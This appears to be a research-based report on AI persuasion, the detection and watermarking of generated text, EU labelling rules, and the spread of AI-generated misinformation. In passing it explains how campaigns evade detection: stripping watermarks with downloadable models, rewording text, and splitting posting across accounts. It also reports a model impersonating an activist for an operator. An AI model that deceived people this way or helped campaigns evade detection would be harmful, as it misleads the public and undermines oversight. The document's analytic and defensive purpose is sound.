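| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Lowered belief | 3.6% | −20.8 points |

(The last column is for conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory.)

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so it is possible to build a capable model that resists this use. Claude, Grok and Gemini were all more persuasive than GPT-4o had been. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini did while making about half as many false claims per hundred, so the differences in persuasiveness did not follow the proportion of false claims.

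### What makes a model persuasive, and for how long

A model's persuasiveness seems to depend more on how many claims it makes than on whether they are true. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

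When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem more like a by-product than the cause of its persuasiveness, because telling another model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive. A model told to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

Extra training can also make a small model persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. An operator could therefore avoid the large companies' models and their safeguards, though it would be hard to collect so many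 conversations with measured changes of opinion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. Most social media posts are about as short as the debaters' replies, so the models may lose much of this advantage in a feed. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the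 partner's claims were inaccurate.

The evidence is mixed on whether conversations persuade people more than single messages do. In 2025, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message from the same model. But PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports trials in which personalised messages and interactive chats did no better than one generic message. One of the chat techniques was motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. If conversations work mainly because they leave room for more facts, a chat spent asking questions would lose that benefit.

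The effects on political opinions fade. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiments. In the comparison with human persuaders, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal for elections and for lasting belief in a conspiracy theory, but much less for R, because a reader who believes a story for only one evening has time to share it. About 40% of the cascades on the Italian Facebook pages ended within five hours.

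### From belief to sharing

In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Claude and Grok raised belief by more than 20 points, but the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting the theory rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Debunking affected sharing much more. Averaged over the four models, it cut the proportion willing to share a supporting post by 23.9 points and raised the proportion willing to share a critical one by 22.2. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they say in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation.

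Nobody published these posts, and participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers reply that such politeness should have affected answers about belief and sharing equally, yet arguing for a theory raised belief substantially and hardly changed sharing. A person who writes a new post about a theory adds a seed, a new point from which the theory can spread through a network. The experiment leaves open whether that person would reshare someone else's post, which takes one click and no writing.

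Experiments with real actions are another reason not to infer behaviour from belief. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. After talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign.

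The researchers had only 15 versions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight, even a correlation of 0.7 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they could have missed a moderate link between attitudes and signing. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause but affected signing mostly among those who already did, which is more informative than the comparison across versions.

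If reposting works like signing a petition, generated text could make a false story spread further without convincing anyone new. In the example at the start of this section, half of the readers believe the story and 3% of believers repost it. Raising that 3% to 3.5% lifts R from 0.8 to 0.9 and doubles the average cascade to ten posts. To do the same by persuasion, a text would have to convince another eighth of all readers. But posting a conspiracy theory risks more embarrassment than signing a petition for a good cause, so the effect on sharing may well be smaller.

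### Outside paid surveys

Nearly all these participants were paid, and they gave the chatbot their attention for several minutes. In the comparison with debaters, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for two seconds and can ignore an invitation to chat. If 10,000 people saw such an invitation, 1% accepted, and the conversation moved each person who accepted by 12 points, the total opinion change would be 1,200 points. A post that moved all 10,000 people by half a point would produce a total change of 5,000 points.

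*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's influence usually depends more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The cost of finding an audience also reduces the savings from automation. Simulations in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. Savings of that size are useful to a campaign but don't give it a new kind of power over public opinion.

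Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. They think AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content and monitor people. This forecast could be wrong if people start discussing politics with chatbots regularly. The effect of a single conversation fades, but none of these studies had participants repeat the same argument with a chatbot every week.

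Experiments during real election campaigns are closer to ordinary life. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes three, conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. But researchers recruited the voters and assigned them a chatbot that promoted one side. Operators have drawn people into conversation without paying them, as when Claude impersonated an Iranian activist to his own contacts, but nobody measured what those people believed before and afterwards.

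The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment on WhatsApp during Brazil's elections in October 2026. People who distrust the electoral system have short conversations with an AI, and the researchers test whether this weakens conspiracy beliefs and strengthens trust in democratic processes. Many Brazilians already get political messages on WhatsApp, so the setting is more realistic than in the surveys. But participants still have to agree to talk, and those who hold the beliefs most firmly may be the least willing.

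## What detection can and cannot find

To find generated propaganda, a platform can examine a single text, everything an account has posted, or the traces that connect many accounts and websites to one operator. Most detection tools analyze one text at a time, even though a single text provides the least evidence.

### Readers and detection programs

Untrained readers are poor at spotting AI-generated text. In 2019 Max Weiss submitted generated comments to a US government website, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, cite his work as an example of how models could manipulate web content. Experience with chatbots helps a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong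 on only one of 300 articles. But a tweet offers far fewer clues than a whole article.

The two main kinds of detection program are trained classifiers, which learn from examples labelled as human or generated, and statistical detectors, which measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that classifiers need retraining for each new model, and that statistical detectors work best with access to the model that wrote the text. Investigators of a covert campaign seldom know which model that was.

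Both kinds of detector score a text and flag it if the score is above a threshold the user chooses. The false positive rate is the fraction of human texts that a detector flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured this rate for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted the label "mixed", Pangram's rate rose sharply and GPTZero's only somewhat. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they both counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. The researchers could not measure how many generated essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used a model.

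Detectors did worse in other tests. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents, in which false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because of differences in editing style. It also cites evidence that detectors often flag non-native speakers' writing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram, whose makers trained it to avoid false positives, had a high false positive rate under some definitions of AI text. When a model polishes a person's draft, or a person edits a model's draft, whether a detector is right can depend on the definition used.

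Detection is even less reliable for short posts. If a detector averages a score over all the tokens (words or parts of words), the average varies more from text to text when there are fewer tokens. Suppose that the tokens' scores are independent and that a threshold flags 1% of human passages of 200 tokens. At 20 tokens, the spread of the averages is √10, or about 3.2, times as wide, and the same threshold flags about 23% of human passages. *How Short Is Too Short?* notes that if the average score of human text shifts as texts get shorter, the detector may instead flag fewer human passages but miss more generated text. The paper proposes that detectors answer "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge.

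*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that some detectors missed many generated texts of 50 words, while others wrongly flagged many human ones. The statistical detector Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of human texts, but the share of generated texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's share rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts. A third detector, Binoculars, performed about equally well at all lengths.

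### The limit on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit that holds for every possible detector, however well designed:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much generated and human texts differ. It is the largest difference in how often any one property occurs in the two kinds of text. If 60% of generated posts and 40% of human posts have some property, and no other property differs more, TV is 0.2.

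The limit follows because being flagged by a detector is a property of a text, so the share of generated texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share caught on the vertical axis, the best possible curve starts at height TV, rises in a straight line to 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV, and then stays there. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 and the area under the flat part is TV, for a total of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

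When the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that flags 1% of human texts can then catch at most 21% of generated ones. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The formula doesn't give the value of TV for real posts. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models get better at imitating people, and their estimates did fall as models grew larger. But they tested small artificial models and versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and could estimate TV only by drastically simplifying the text. Today's chatbots also write in distinctive ways, because their makers train them to be helpful as well as to imitate human writing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions frequent use of "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X,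 it's Y".

Detector tests give a minimum value for TV, because the difference between a detector's true and false positive rates can't exceed TV. Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of the longer texts with 1% false positives, so TV was at least 0.71 for those texts. For 50-word texts, its results imply only that TV was at least 0.31. These values apply only to the models and writers in the test, and an operator can ask a model for a different style. Generated text is generally harder to detect after a person or another model rewrites it.

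### When most posts are human

When generated posts are rare, even a good detector flags many human posts by mistake. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are generated, and that a detector catches 90% of those while also flagging 1% of human posts. It finds 9,000 of the 10,000 generated posts but also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 human ones, so more than half of the posts it flags are human. If 30% of the posts were generated, the same detector would find 270,000 of them and wrongly flag 7,000 human posts, so about 97% of the posts it flagged would be generated.

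A platform could require two detectors to agree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran versions of Pangram and Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, before capable language models were in wide use. If the detectors made mistakes independently, both should have flagged about 5,422 of the same pages. The actual overlap was 5,278 pages. In the example above, two independent detectors with 1% false positives each would both flag only about 99 human posts. Both would still flag at least 8,100 generated posts, and probably more, because the study found that texts one detector recognises easily tend to be easy for the other.

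The detectors did worse on actual web pages. Together, the two flagged 0.3% of the human-written pages, a rate that would produce about 3,000 false accusations among 990,000 human posts. That error rate may be acceptable for estimating how much of the web is AI-generated, since researchers can subtract the expected errors from the total, but it is much less acceptable for deciding which accounts to suspend.

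### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to its output so that generated text is easier to recognise later. Google DeepMind published a method called SynthID-Text in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about the weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A random number would normally decide which word is used, but with the watermark the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a text matches the key's choices unusually often.

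Short texts are harder to check for a watermark than long ones, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a text contains some choices between two equally good words, and the key favours one word in each pair. A watermarked text always uses the favoured word, while a human writer picks it half the time by chance. With 20 such choices, a human text matches every one about once in a million. With five, it does so once in 32, so a checker who flagged every perfect match would flag about 3% of human posts. Real choices are rarely this even, and many words have no alternative. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where the second word of the title has to follow the first. A factual post may therefore carry very little of the pattern.

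OpenAI's published figures show the same weakness. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI says the technology is early and has significant limitations, and it is giving researchers access to the detector first. Anthropic had published no error rates by mid-August, according to The Next Web (2026), which observed that the mark catches honest users but misses people who deliberately evade it.

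Watermarking depends on the model maker, who has to apply the key while the model is writing. An outsider without the key can't test for the pattern, and Claude's key can't be used to identify text from another company's model. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers controls how it picks words, so they can leave the watermark out. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that watermarking has to cover all the major models to prevent misuse, because otherwise an adversary can use one without a watermark. Most of the reported agent campaigns already used modified, downloadable models.

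A watermark can also implicate the wrong party. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) compared five kinds of technique and found that none met all of the EU's criteria. Marks that survive editing can be forged, because someone can add malicious content to a marked text and leave the mark in place. Digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file) is hard to forge but easy to remove. Puccetti also suggests a central checking service that would pass a text to each participating company's detector. Users would not have to test for every company's mark separately, but the companies would have to agree to take part.

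Honest uses of Claude can also leave a watermark. A translation by Claude carries it because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that proofreading could also trigger the mark, though Anthropic's later explanation says that a few corrections may be too little to register. The mark indicates that Claude was probably involved, but does not show whether it wrote or edited the text.

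### The EU's duty to mark generated text

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to add such marks to its output in a machine-readable form. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date, while older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

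The Act does not prescribe a method. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that gives companies practical steps for complying. About 190 organisations have signed it. Southern (2026) reports in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that the code does not require a watermark on free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 English words, so the requirement does not cover most social media posts and comments.

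Companies apply the rules differently. Anthropic marks text from new Claude models worldwide and is adding marks to older ones (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for users in the EU, and that customers who connect their own software to its models could opt in anywhere (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Software that runs fake accounts normally uses that kind of connection, and its operator has no reason to opt in. An operator outside the EU who uses ChatGPT directly would also get unmarked text.

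Those who publish generated text have a separate duty to label it if it informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that this duty applies only when there has been no human review or editorial control. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that signatories must also ensure that a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The exception suits a newspaper whose editors check a generated summary, but it could also cover some of the Iranian articles, which real editors reviewed before publication without knowing who had sent them. Operators who hide their identity are unlikely to label their work, and it is hard to collect fines from them.

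### Accounts

An investigator who suspects an account can usually examine more than one of its posts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. The limit on AUROC is based on the TV for a single text. For a collection of texts from the same source, the TV approaches 1 as the collection grows, unless human and generated texts are statistically identical. Differences too small to be informative in one post can therefore add up to strong evidence across many posts.

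The earlier property, which occurs in 60% of generated posts and 40% of human ones, shows how quickly this happens. The table is based on the assumptions that every post on an account comes from the same kind of writer and that the posts are independent.

| Posts examined | Flag the account if the property occurs in | Human accounts flagged | Model-written accounts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | that post | 40% | 60% |
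| 10 | at least 8 posts | 1.2% | 17% |
| 100 | at least 52 posts | 1.0% | 96% |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of texts needed for detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and generated text. Halving that distance therefore requires about four times as many posts. Their result and the limit found by Sadasivan and colleagues are both correct, but the two groups disagree about which situation is typical. A teacher may have one essay from a student, while a platform may have years of an account's posts.

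These assumptions favour the investigator, however. If a person writes half of an account's posts and a model writes the rest, the property occurs in 50% of the posts, and the 100-post rule catches only 38% of such accounts instead of 96%. An operator can also spread a campaign over many accounts that each post very little. The most troubling assumption is that human writers are alike. If the property occurs in 60% of one person's posts, perhaps because English is her second language, the rule will flag her 96% of the time, and collecting more of her posts would make the false accusation more likely.

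Besides text, bot detectors typically consider how often an account posts, how old it is, whom it follows and what its profile looks like, and compare this with known bots and known people. They can miss new kinds of bots because they are trained on older ones. The fox8 accounts of 2023 got past both a standard bot detector and programs that look for generated text, although some of their tweets were plainly refusals written by ChatGPT.

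This failure affects research as well as enforcement. The bot-removal test on true and false news would be less convincing on today's posts, because accounts run by language models could remain in the data and be counted as people.

### Campaigns

Besides producing text, the people running a campaign have to register websites, obtain accounts, pay for services and get the material in front of the intended readers. Investigators look for coincidences in these activities, such as accounts that repeatedly post the same links within seconds of one another, or websites with the same owner, server or registration date. LKM's news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. Even if a model had thoroughly reworded each one, the timing would have been the same.

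Unrelated accounts can behave alike by chance, so matches between accounts need to be interpreted as carefully as detector scores. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-billion chance of posting the same five links within a minute of each other, about 500 innocent pairs will do so. If only one innocent pair in a thousand also shares an independent technical trace, such as a server, the expected number falls to 0.5. Investigators therefore look for larger groups and for several kinds of connection at once.

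People also coordinate openly. Activists agree to post at the same hour, fans share the same links, and strangers react to the same breaking news. Timing can show that accounts acted together, but investigators need other evidence to show that one operator secretly controls them. Without it, they may mistake a political movement for a botnet.

An operator can make a campaign harder to notice, but this usually makes it slower or limits its reach. In the earlier example, Farid had to see a claim from three accounts in a week. The accounts could post on different days in different words and still persuade him, so a search for posts made in the same minute would miss them. But all three must reach Farid, so the accounts in a campaign aimed at many people like him will have unusually similar audiences. Similar audiences are weaker evidence than a shared server, because real friends often have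 the same followers too.

Companies that run models can also examine the operators' prompts. A request for 50 tweets complaining about fuel prices looks suspicious, even if each tweet looks innocent by itself. A company can also log its model's output and compare suspicious text with it, one of the five techniques Puccetti reviewed. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that storing users' conversations for this purpose could cause serious privacy problems. Neither approach works for models that operators run on their own computers, though an investigator can still trace the accounts and websites that publish the text.

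The public record makes detection at this level look better than it is, because it contains only the campaigns that someone found. Such detection will still probably hold up better than text detection as models improve, because a better model may leave fewer traces in its writing but doesn't give a campaign's operators a new server, a bank account or a history of genuine followers.

### Generated and false are different questions

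Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text could not determine whether a post was true. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts are AI-generated and 300 of those are false, while 900 of the 9,000 posts written by people are false. Removing every generated post would remove 700 true posts and leave 900 of the 1,200 false ones. These proportions are invented, but people wrote many falsehoods before they had language models.

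Operators also use models to write text that is true or that expresses an opinion, as in the Iranian articles. In that case, they deceived readers about who the author was. Fact-checkers and text detectors are not designed to find this kind of deception, but tracing the accounts would reveal it.

Checking a claim requires evidence, such as a public record, a witness or a measurement, and the answer is the same whoever wrote it. Fact-checkers do this work, and so do users who write notes beneath posts on some platforms. It takes longer than running a detector, and many cascades end within hours. But one finding can apply to every version of a claim. If the tap water in Ana's town is safe, a laboratory report refutes her original post and a hundred generated rewordings of it, including those no detector would recognise.

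## Whether AI-generated falsehoods spread further than others

Most of the evidence on whether AI-generated falsehoods spread further than others concerns images and videos. This is because most studies rely on cases where a person or program recognised the content as AI-generated, which is much harder with text.

### Misleading posts on X

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) used Community Notes, which are corrections that X users write beneath misleading posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only if users with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. The researchers collected 94,343 such notes on 82,076 posts, covering January 2023 to January 2025. They used the language model Gemma 3 to label the notes, and counted a post as AI-generated if at least one of its notes mentioned AI-generated content, which gave 6,024 posts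 (7.33%). Three people checked samples of the model's labels and agreed with 83% to 99% of them, depending on the type of label.

| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of followers | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Average age of account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Rated low in believability | 77% | 62% |
| Rated low in potential harm | 38% | 28% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
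| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| No image or video | 13% | 30% |

The accounts behind AI-generated posts were smaller on average, though still sizable, and leaned somewhat further to the right. Gemma 3 rated the posts' believability and potential harm and was told that every post had been flagged as misleading, so its ratings do not measure what ordinary readers believed. In both groups, it rated about 6% of posts high in believability and about 5% high in potential harm, so the groups differed mainly in how many posts it rated low or medium.

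On average, the AI-generated posts received 16.9% more reposts, 47.8% more likes and 40.2% more views than the others. Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, tone, believability, harm, type of media, date and several account features, and found that AI-generated posts still had 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more views. Including an image or video was associated with a larger increase in reposts than being AI-generated. Posts with images received 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos received 46% more.

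The adjusted figures imply only about 3% more reposts per view (1.159 divided by 1.123). This small increase could explain the whole difference in reposts and views if the reproduction number R is fairly high. The expected number of reposts is R₀/(1 − R), where R₀ is the number that the original post causes directly. If people become 3% more likely to repost what they see, both R₀ and R rise by 3%. If R starts at 0.8, reposts rise by 17% and views by 14%, close to what the study found. If R starts at 0.5, reposts rise by only 6%, and something else must account for the rest, such as X's ranking system showing the posts to more people. Drolsbach and colleagues did not estimate R, so their results fit either explanation.

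The way posts enter the sample may also exaggerate the difference. Someone has to notice a post before writing a note about it, and a post from a smaller account may have to do unusually well to be noticed. AI-generated posts came more often from smaller accounts, so the sample may contain the ones that spread well alongside fairly ordinary posts by famous people. Adjusting for follower numbers does not correct for this, because the posts that failed to spread and were never flagged are still missing from the sample.

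The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) summarises research finding that some deepfake posts (realistic AI-made imitations of people) drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content during the Dutch elections of October 2025. Selection is an even bigger problem here, because the figure compares some of the most successful posts with an average and so does not show how well a typical deepfake did. The overall volume of AI content was also relatively low.

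### Generated text that nobody recognised

Only about 760 of the 6,024 AI-generated posts, less than 1% of the whole sample, had no image or video. Some of those may still have been about pictures, because one example in the study is a post that links to a deepfake hosted elsewhere. The regression has a single term for all AI-generated posts, so the 16% advantage in reposts mostly describes posts with images and videos.

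A note writer can point to a distorted hand in a picture or find the photograph it was made from. A fluent false paragraph has no such clues, and detection programs are unreliable on short posts. A note on such a post will probably explain why the claim is false without mentioning AI, so the study will count the post as human-made.

The notes mention AI for 9% of the posts with media but only 3.2% of the roughly 23,700 posts without. If AI had actually generated 20% of the posts without media, nearly 4,000 of them would be wrongly counted as not AI-generated. Nobody knows whether those posts spread better or worse than human ones, so the error could make AI's advantage look too small or too large.

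### AI content in the 2024 US election

*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used detection programs, so it did not depend on anyone having flagged a post. Counting only posts with an AI label would miss a great deal. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that most of the AI-generated content French parties uploaded during that year's municipal elections was unlabelled, even where it contained a watermark.

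Chen and colleagues analysed 24.7 million election-related posts and about 2.5 million images that 3.1 million users shared between July and September 2024. They used GPT-4o to detect AI-generated images and trained a smaller model to detect AI-generated text. They classified 12.33% of the images and 1.37% of the texts as AI-generated. They did not check whether the content was false, so these figures include campaign art, jokes and ordinary opinions.

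The figure for text is less certain than it looks. Both detectors scored 0.96 in tests on F1, a measure that combines the share of AI items caught with the share of flags that were correct. A detector that catches 93% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would get that score on a test set split evenly between the two. Applied to 24.7 million posts, it would wrongly flag about 247,000 human posts. The study flagged about 339,000 posts in total, so at those rates most of the flagged posts would be human-written, and the true share of AI-generated posts would be about 0.4%. The detector could also miss text from models or prompts unlike those in its training data.

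The image result is more reliable, because 12.33% is well above any plausible error rate from the test. Even if GPT-4o wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary images and caught 96% of generated ones, the true share would be about 9%. But the test used clearly sorted pictures, and its error rates may not apply to political memes, which often mix photographs, drawings and edited text.

Chen and colleagues also report that about 3% of text spreaders accounted for 80% of the AI text, and 10% of image spreaders for 80% of the AI images. The 3% seems to be a share of everyone who posted text, including the great majority who posted no AI text, so it may not indicate the extreme concentration that other researchers found for fake news, where 0.3% of a panel of US voters shared 80%. About 171,000 users shared the 339,000 generated texts. If 3% of those users had shared 80% of the texts, the other 166,000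 would have shared only 68,000 between them, although by definition each shared at least one. By the same reasoning, about half of the users who shared any AI images accounted for 80% of those images. So AI content was much less concentrated among its sharers than the percentages suggest, although wrongly flagged posts scattered among ordinary users would also make it look less concentrated.

To find influential accounts, Chen and colleagues ranked users by h-index, counting only posts with AI content, and identified 303 superspreaders. These were more likely than other users to lean right, pay for X Premium and behave like automated accounts. The researchers could calculate bot scores only for accounts created before May 2023, so they have none for accounts created specifically for the 2024 campaign.

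### Image cascades on Reddit

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, studied 5,660 image posts from five Reddit forums, including r/conspiracy, r/politics and r/deepfakes. They grouped the posts into 1,804 cascades, mainly by matching image addresses and using Reddit's own records of reposts. One program labelled posts as misinformation and another labelled images as AI-generated. They then trained models to predict which cascades would score high on structural virality, the average distance between posts in a cascade's repost tree. The best model reached an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for text detectors) of 0.998, meaning it ranked a viral cascade above a non-viral one 99.8% of the time.

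This score is less remarkable than it would be for a prediction made when the first post appeared, because the model had much more information than was available then. The strongest predictors were the numbers of posts in each cascade that the programs had labelled as misinformation or as AI-generated. Most posts in a cascade share the same image, so a program that labels the image as AI-generated should label nearly every copy. If such an image appears 30 times, the count is about 30, which is almost the size of the cascade. Since larger cascades usually have higher structural virality, the counts gave the model a large part of the answer.

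The other inputs had a similar problem. The researchers averaged the text and image features over all the posts in the finished cascade, including posts made after the cascade began. They left out depth because it was too directly tied to virality, but they kept the counts, even in the model that used only "content" features, which had an AUC of 0.957. A fair test would use only the information available at an early point, such as an hour after the first post.

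The shapes of the cascades also depend partly on an assumption. When Reddit had no record of where a repost came from, Chauhan and colleagues linked it to the post immediately before it in time. This produces a chain even if everyone found the image on the same website. In all four groups they compared, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as in a chain, so depth adds no information about how the image travelled.

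Cascades labelled as both misinformation and AI-generated averaged 27 posts, compared with 2.6 for those labelled only as misinformation and 5.1 for those labelled only as AI-generated. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the combination spreads exceptionally well, but labelling errors could also produce this result, because a cascade with more posts has more chances to be wrongly labelled and put in the combined group. The misinformation program's labels differed from human judgement on about one post title in five. If one flagged title is enough to label a whole cascade, and the program wrongly flags a fifth of harmless titles, a single harmless post has a 20% chance of a false label, while a cascade of 27 differently titled harmless posts has a 99.8% chance.

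Among individual posts, however, AI images averaged fewer upvotes, whether or not they were labelled as misinformation. Posts labelled only as AI-generated averaged 1,809 upvotes, against 6,321 for posts with neither label. Posts with both labels averaged 22,991, against 35,567 for those labelled only as misinformation. These differences may reflect the forums more than the images, because r/deepfakes probably supplied many of the AI images and has a much smaller audience than r/politics. The study is poor evidence for either conclusion, and the modest advantage on X remains the better estimate for images and videos.

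### Fact-checkers' counts

Fact-checkers in the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that monitors disinformation in Europe, count how many of their articles concern AI-generated or AI-altered content. EDMO reported a record in October 2025 (*AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles*, 2025). In December, after a steady rise over the preceding months, the share was 16% (252 of 1,605 articles; EDMO, 2026). It fell in August 2026 and returned to its June level of 15% in September (235 of 1,525 articles), according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). The growth of late 2025 therefore seems to have levelled off.

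EDMO lists five false stories as the most widely circulated in Europe in September. One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another, about Ukrainians being forcibly taken to the front, was partly AI-generated. Nearly all the examples in EDMO's section on AI are images or videos, which would be consistent with fact-checkers having the same difficulty with text as Community Notes writers.

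These percentages cover only claims that fact-checkers chose because they were prominent and could be checked. AI's share also depends on how many other falsehoods are circulating. In August, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, set off a wave of false stories about immigrants. If most of those stories used old photographs or plain text, AI's share would have fallen even if the number of AI-generated falsehoods had not.

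ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), based on fact-checks from around the world, found AI involved in 94 of 379 claims in May 2026, or 25%. According to the report, total claims had fallen by 56% since the previous period and AI-related claims by 68%, which implies that the earlier share was about 34%. This drop of nine percentage points is probably due more to changes in which claims were sampled than to changes in what people were posting.

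### The argument that demand sets the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already cheap to make, free to read and available in enormous numbers, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. A small group of people with strong partisan views or a distrust of institutions accounted for most of the consumption, and they had no trouble finding material. More supply would increase consumption only if many people wanted misinformation and could not get it. Simon and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because one false story can substitute for another that supports the same broad narrative.

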